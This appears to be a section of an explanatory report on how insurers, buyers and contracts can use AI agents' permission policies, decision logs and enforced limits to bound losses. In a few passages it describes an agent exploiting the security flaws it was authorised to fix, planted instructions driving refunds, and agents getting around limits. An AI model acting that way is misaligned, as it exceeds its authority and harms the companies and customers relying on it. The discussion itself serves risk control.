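Until recently, ordinary business insurance covered many losses involving AI because the contracts didn't exclude them. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026). About twenty years ago, insurers similarly found that they were paying for hacking losses they had never priced into their standard contracts. They responded by excluding those losses and selling cyber insurance separately.

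The new standard wording comes from Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts the forms that most US general liability insurers build on. Insurers can choose among three optional exclusions, dated January 2026:

| Form | What it excludes if the loss arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
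| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which covers any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text and code. A language model clearly fits this definition, so an agent built on one does too.

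Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that an insurance marketplace counted 4,078 state-level filings for these exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, so the count doesn't show how many companies have lost cover.

A good permission policy makes no difference under these forms, because the exclusion depends on whether generative AI caused the loss, regardless of how well the company controlled it. Northgate's decision log could even be the insurer's best evidence that the exclusion applies. In Rosanes's example, a contractor who uses AI for only one estimate on a job may have no cover if that estimate contributes to a later claim. A company in this position has a reason to keep fewer records, although an insurer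 should want it to keep more.

Insurers could offer cover in exchange for evidence. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues for this, noting that cyber insurers already ask applicants about their safeguards. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes a real contract that excludes any claim "in any way involving" generative AI, and reminds customers that they can negotiate such wording. Northgate might offer proof of an enforced refund limit and ask the insurer to cover mistaken refunds within it.

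### Cover for agents, and what insurers ask

Cyber insurers are generally clarifying how existing wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). QBE, for example, says it still covers a conventional cyber incident if AI led to it.

The difficult cases are those without an attacker. Claims Journal describes an agent that a company authorises to enter its network and repair security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws and exposes sensitive data. Cyber insurance usually pays after a security event such as unauthorised access, so the company and its insurer could argue for years over whether one occurred.

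A permission policy could help settle that argument if the insurance contract defined an unauthorised action as one that the permission policy in force forbade. This definition would also reward strict policies. Northgate's version 9 allows everything, so no action under it would count as unauthorised and the insurer would owe nothing. But a company whose carefully written policy overlooked one dangerous action would also be uninsured for that action, so customers would probably want separate cover for honest mistakes in the rules.

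Armilla, Munich Re (through aiSure) and AXA XL sell insurance specifically for AI, covering risks such as a model performing badly or inventing facts, according to Claims Journal. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies evidence to insurers, warns in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that such cover is usually narrow and that the maximum payout can be low for the risk involved.

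No insurer seems to ask for an agent's policy file or decision log in a published application form, though some may ask privately. Armilla's *From Paper Policies to Real Oversight* lists questions about where a company uses AI, who is responsible for it, what it does in daily use and how the company detects incidents. Armilla reports that applicants have been turned down because their governance and monitoring were inadequate, even though their models were not inherently unsafe. The cyber insurer Resilience acknowledges in *The AI governance gap* that the industry still lacks consistent standards for judging AI risk.

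The start-up Harbor may not need to ask for a policy file. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor has raised $10 million to monitor all of a client's agents, block bad calls and insure the remaining risk. An insurer that ran the enforcement point would know which rules were in force and would have its own log. That would solve much of the evidence problem, but after a loss the company deciding whether to pay would also hold the main record of what happened, so Northgate should insist on its own copy of the log.

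### What cyber insurance has learned from questionnaires

Cyber insurers have asked applicants about their security for years, and some have compared the answers with later claims. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan found that clients who applied strict standard settings to their computers, known as hardening, were nearly six times less likely to have a cyber incident. Clients who used multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, were only 1.4 times less likely to have one, and they had to use it for all critical access to get much benefit.

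These figures are limited because the companies described their own security, and those that hardened their systems may also have had better staff. The results still suggest that a yes-or-no question can miss the important detail, which for MFA is how much of the system it protects. A question such as "Do you restrict what your agents may do?" would have the same problem.

Nobody seems to have published similar data on agents' permissions and insurance claims. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026 and found that standard cyber controls would not have helped in 329 of them and would have helped only partly in the other 28. She explains in Hinton's article that MFA establishes who is logging in, but not whether an authorised AI decision is "accurate, appropriate or within authority".

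A permission policy deals directly with authority, but Kenneally's count doesn't show how many of the incidents such a policy would have prevented. Some, such as invented legal citations, involve only text. She also coded the incidents herself and has a commercial interest in new kinds of evidence. With little work, an insurer could make a first estimate of what permission policies are worth by checking which of the 357 incidents a rule on tool calls would have stopped.

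### Travelers v. International Control Services

A 2022 dispute shows the danger of relying on an applicant's answers. In April that year, Travelers sold International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, cyber insurance worth $1 million, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022). Travelers said ICS had stated in its application that it required MFA for email, remote network access, and access to servers and other internal systems.

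Ransomware hit ICS in May. In July Travelers asked a federal court to cancel the contract, alleging that ICS used MFA only on its firewall. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that Travelers said it would not have sold the cover if it had known this. Insurance Journal later reported that in late August the two sides agreed to cancel the contract from its first day, with no cover for any past or future claim, so the court did not have to decide whether ICS's answers were false.

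A file listing the login rule for each system might have exposed the gap between the firewall and the servers before Travelers sold the cover. But ICS could have submitted a file describing rules it did not enforce. Travelers would have learned more from trying to log in to one server without a second code than from either the form or the file. Forrester's *Who's Responsible For Cyber Insurance Policy Misrepresentations?* argues that failing to check such statements is costly for both parties. ICS learned that its cover was in doubt only after the attack, when it was too late to correct the problem or buy other insurance for the loss.

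For Northgate's email agent, the equivalent check would be to send the message with Lee as a hidden recipient before the insurer signs. The insurer would also need to know about later changes, because an answer that was correct in April can be wrong by June. A versioned policy makes this easier because the contract can require Northgate to report every new version that adds a permission.

### AIUC-1 and its tests of tool calls

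One certificate for agents already requires regular tests of this kind. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched a private standard called AIUC-1 in 2025. Outside auditors examine a company's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, includes the text of the standard. Five of its requirements bear directly on permissions:

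| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| A003 | Limit the agent's access to data according to its task, role and context |
| B006 | Restrict the agent to approved services, and raise an alert if it tries to go further |
| D003 | Allow only approved tools, check their arguments, cap the rate and value of transactions, and log the calls |
| D004 | Have outside experts test the agent's tool calls at least every three months |
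| E004 | Decide which changes need approval, and record who approved them |

For an agent that makes refunds, AIUC would expect the company to show how it has configured tool permissions, what limits apply and what calls the agent has made. A tester would then try to get the agent to take unauthorised actions. This seems to be the closest any insurer has come to asking for a policy file and a decision log, though the company shows the evidence to an auditor and can use any format. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that machine-readable formats might help with reuse and comparison but should remain optional.

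AIUC-1's main recommendations include limits on rates and amounts, and it lists human approval of sensitive tool calls as a supplementary control. This priority seems right, because many of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, while a limit works as well on the five-hundredth refund of the day as on the first.

The standard's weaknesses are mostly in how AIUC runs it. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that the supplier decides which agent to certify and chooses its own auditor. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, took fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified unsafe agents. That is a real incentive,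 but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC itself pays, and AIUC would have no claims to pay for certificate holders who don't buy its insurance.

The certified agent can also differ from the one in use. Suppose a supplier certifies its refund agent with a limit of €200, and Northgate raises the limit to €2,000 after buying it. AIUC acknowledges that certificates held by a supplier don't show whether a customer has configured the product properly. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly test.

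### How a limit can bound a loss: the refund agent

An insurer normally estimates how often a loss will happen and how much each one will cost. Agents have too little claims history for insurers to estimate how often losses will happen. An enforced limit doesn't solve that problem, but it can cap the cost of each fault.

As an illustration, suppose Northgate's refund agent may refund up to €200 at a time and make up to 500 refunds in any 24 hours. Northgate needs two days to notice a fault and stop the agent. The most it can lose through the refund tool is then:

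€200 × 500 refunds × 2 days = €200,000

The ceiling is the same whether the cause is a planted instruction, a software bug or a model that misunderstands the refund rules. The insurer can't tell how often such faults will happen, but it knows that one in ten years would cost at most €20,000 a year on average, and three in one year at most €600,000. Without the limits, it could not put a ceiling on the loss from even one fault. The real loss would usually be smaller, because some of the refunds would have been due anyway and Northgate might recover others.

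AIUC suggests that banks record nearly the same figures for their agents: the maximum value and speed of transactions, and the time it takes to detect, contain or reverse an error. AWS likewise recommends rate limits to contain the damage an agent can do.

A reader could easily overlook the difference between "500 a day" and "500 in any 24 hours", but it affects the insurer's exposure. If the count restarted at midnight, a fault that began at noon on Monday and lasted 48 hours would fall on three calendar days. The agent could make 500 refunds on each of them, and the ceiling would rise by half, to €300,000.

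Two of the three numbers come from the policy, but the third, the time to notice and stop a fault, depends on Northgate's staff and monitoring. Each day the fault went unnoticed, the agent could lose another €100,000. An insurer could run a drill that sends a series of obviously wrong refunds to a test account, and measure how long Northgate takes to notice and stop them.

Faster detection helps less than one might expect. If Northgate cut the time from two days to two hours, the ceiling would fall only to €100,000, because the agent could make all 500 refunds in the first few minutes. Adding a limit of 50 refunds in any hour would bring the ceiling down to €20,000:

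€200 × 50 refunds × 2 hours = €20,000

The agent could still make 500 refunds in a ten-hour working day, so the extra limit would cause Northgate little trouble unless many customers asked for refunds at once.

### Losses that escape the limit

The ceiling holds only if every refund passes through the enforcement point and the count stays accurate when several requests arrive at once. In Peng's test of Cedar, the count did not stay accurate. A second copy of the agent with its own count would double the effective ceiling, and an agent that could also run commands on the payment system might avoid it. An insurer should also ask who can raise the ceiling and whether the insurer would be told.

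Other losses don't pass through the refund tool. An agent that wrongly refuses refunds may cause complaints and lawsuits without ever calling it. The agent may also make promises in writing. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount. If Northgate's agent told 10,000 customers that they were entitled to €200 each, Northgate might have to honour some of those promises, whatever limit applied to the agent's payments.

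A leak of personal data is harder to bound, because one email can hold a million records. Northgate could limit how many records the agent reads in a day, but the cost per record would depend on what the records contained and who received them. Some leaks also come from a sequence of calls that are each permitted, and Microsoft says its toolkit does not yet check such sequences as a whole.

The insurer's greatest worry is probably the same fault in many companies at once. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera that passes an entire defective production run, producing thousands of identical claims. If 1,000 insured companies used the same refund agent with Northgate's limits, one faulty update could cost up to:

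1,000 × €200,000 = €200 million

An insurer might be able to see this by looking at many companies' permission policies together, though not from any single one. If it knew which agent software and limits each customer used, it could add up the limits and stop selling cover for a popular agent before the total became too large. This would be one of the best reasons for insurers to want policies in a common format. They would need only a few fields, such as the product's name and version, the limits on each payment tool, and the detection time.

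### What buyers ask for now

Public buyers have written several sets of terms for AI, but they do not seem to have asked for machine-readable permissions in any of them. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies in April 2025 to avoid dependence on one supplier, to keep suppliers from training commercial models on the government's non-public data without consent, and to monitor the AI they bought. In December 2025 it told agencies buying language models to ask for documents such as an acceptable use policy. An acceptable use policy covers what people may do with the product but not what the product may do by itself, so it is not a permission policy.

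The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for many federal agencies, published a draft AI clause in March 2026. It mainly covered topics such as government data ownership, the use of American AI and incident reporting. Agencies can already demand an SBOM in a contract, and FedRAMP accepts machine-readable evidence about cloud services, so asking to see an agent's permissions would not be a big change.

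The EU's model contract clauses for buying AI, updated in March 2025, come closer. They are voluntary and meant for public organisations, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version follows AI Act duties such as documentation, logging and human oversight. The parties describe the particular system in annexes, where a buyer could attach a permission policy without changing the clauses.

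Private buyers often use standard security questionnaires, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's CAIQ, Shared Assessments' SIG or, among universities, HECVAT. These save suppliers from answering a different form for every customer, and newer editions cover AI. But they mostly collect yes-or-no answers and explanations, so the buyer, much like Travelers, is relying on the other party's own answers.

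A procurement officer could improve on all of these by asking the supplier to demonstrate what happens when its agent attempts a forbidden refund, and to provide the log entry and the version of the policy that blocked it. This would take perhaps half an hour and would work with any policy language.

### Who should write the policy

Suppose Northgate buys its refund agent from a supplier. The supplier knows what each tool can do, including side effects that Northgate might miss, such as a calendar tool that emails invited guests. Northgate knows which refunds it should make, who may approve larger ones and how much it can afford to lose. If the supplier writes the whole policy, it will probably set limits that suit an average customer, but Northgate may fail to restrict a tool it doesn't understand if it writes the policy alone.

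The supplier and Northgate should therefore divide the work. The supplier would provide a list of tools with their effects and a starting policy that denies everything not needed for refunds. Northgate would set the amounts and approval rules. Products for AIUC-1 already divide the work in roughly this way. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Reliability Controls* is a ready-made, versioned set of rules that restricts tool calls, but the customer writes the list of tools each agent may use. A template is a good starting point for Northgate, but it still has to be completed.

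### A contract tied to a version

Once both sides agree on the policy, they can make it part of the contract. The central terms might look like this:

```
1. The agent runs only under policy refund-agent, version 4,
   hash 7c1e..., with the tools and data listed in Annex A.
2. The supplier may remove a permission at once, and must
   tell Northgate the same day.
3. The supplier may add a permission, a tool or a data source
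   only after Northgate approves a new version in writing.
4. The supplier keeps every version and the decision log
   for three years.
5. If the agent makes a refund that the agreed version forbids,
   the supplier pays for it.
```

The second term lets the supplier react quickly to an attack. A sudden restriction could stop legitimate refunds, so Northgate needs to hear about it the same day. If the policy is written in Cedar, a solver can check whether a new version adds any permission, which would prevent most arguments over whether the second or third term applies.

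The contract has to mention tools and data because an agent can gain power while the policy file stays the same. AIUC's list of changes that should trigger a new assessment also includes a new model, different prompt instructions, and changes to monitoring. Northgate could accept a new model without changing version 4, since the refund limits would still hold. But it should ask for a retest, because the new model might refund different customers or find a way around the limits that the old model never tried.

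The fifth term gives the supplier a financial reason to enforce the policy. It is also fairly easy to apply, since the payment records show the refunds and version 4 shows which were forbidden. Northgate would bear the cost of bad refunds that version 4 allowed, because it chose the amounts. A supplier will probably insist on a maximum liability, and the €200,000 ceiling is a sensible starting point, although losses could exceed it if the limits themselves failed.

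Small customers may lack the bargaining power to get such terms. A large supplier will not negotiate a separate policy with each of 10,000 shops. It could still publish the strict starting policy, announce new versions in advance and let each shop tighten its own limits.

### Keeping the policy confidential

Not everyone should see the full policy. A fraudster who read version 4 would learn that a refund request for €199 is within the agent's limit. Customers who knew the largest discount a sales agent could offer would ask for it, and a competitor could copy approval rules that took years to develop. AIUC-1 includes a requirement (B003) to limit the technical details that companies publish about their systems, including configurations.

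A policy should still work when outsiders know its rules. The €200,000 ceiling, for example, holds even if fraudsters know the limits. When a company says its agent would be unsafe if outsiders read the policy, an insurer should treat that as a warning that the policy may be weak.

Northgate can share evidence without publishing the file, in at least three ways:

| | An auditor reads the full policy | Northgate sends a summary | Northgate obtains a signed answer to one question |
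|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider learns | The auditor's findings | The main limits, in ordinary language | One precise fact |
| What remains secret | Most of the policy, if the auditor is discreet | Exact thresholds and lists | Everything else, unless there are many questions |
| How it can mislead | The auditor may miss a fault or want to please a paying client | The summary may leave out an exception | The outsider may ask the wrong question |
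| Cost | Highest | Low | Low, if software can analyse the policy |

An auditor is worth the cost when a large loss is possible, because only someone with the full policy and access to the running system can look for problems that nobody thought to ask about. A summary suits an early comparison of suppliers. It is the weakest evidence of the three because the buyer can't check it against the policy's hash. An auditor could, however, confirm that the summary matches the policy.

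Signed answers are less familiar and may be the most useful for routine purchases and renewals. For the refund agent, one might look like this:

```
question:   Can the agent refund more than €200
            without a person's approval?
answer:     no
policy:     refund-agent, version 4, hash 7c1e...
date:       4 December 2026
signed by:  the auditor
```

If the policy is in Cedar, the auditor could use a solver to prove the answer. The signer matters as much as the method. If Northgate signs the answer itself, the insurer has little more assurance than Travelers had from ICS, although a statement this precise is harder to explain away if it is false. An auditor's signature is better. A signed record from protected hardware could also show that version 4 was running.

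Asking too many questions would reveal the policy itself. Someone who knew that an agent's spending limit was a whole number of euros between 1 and 1,000 could find it with ten yes-or-no questions by halving the range each time. Insurers and buyers could instead agree on a short standard list, asking for example whether an agent can pay a new recipient, delete records or contact outsiders without approval. Suppliers could answer from a policy written in any policy language, and customers could compare suppliers' answers without seeing their policy files.
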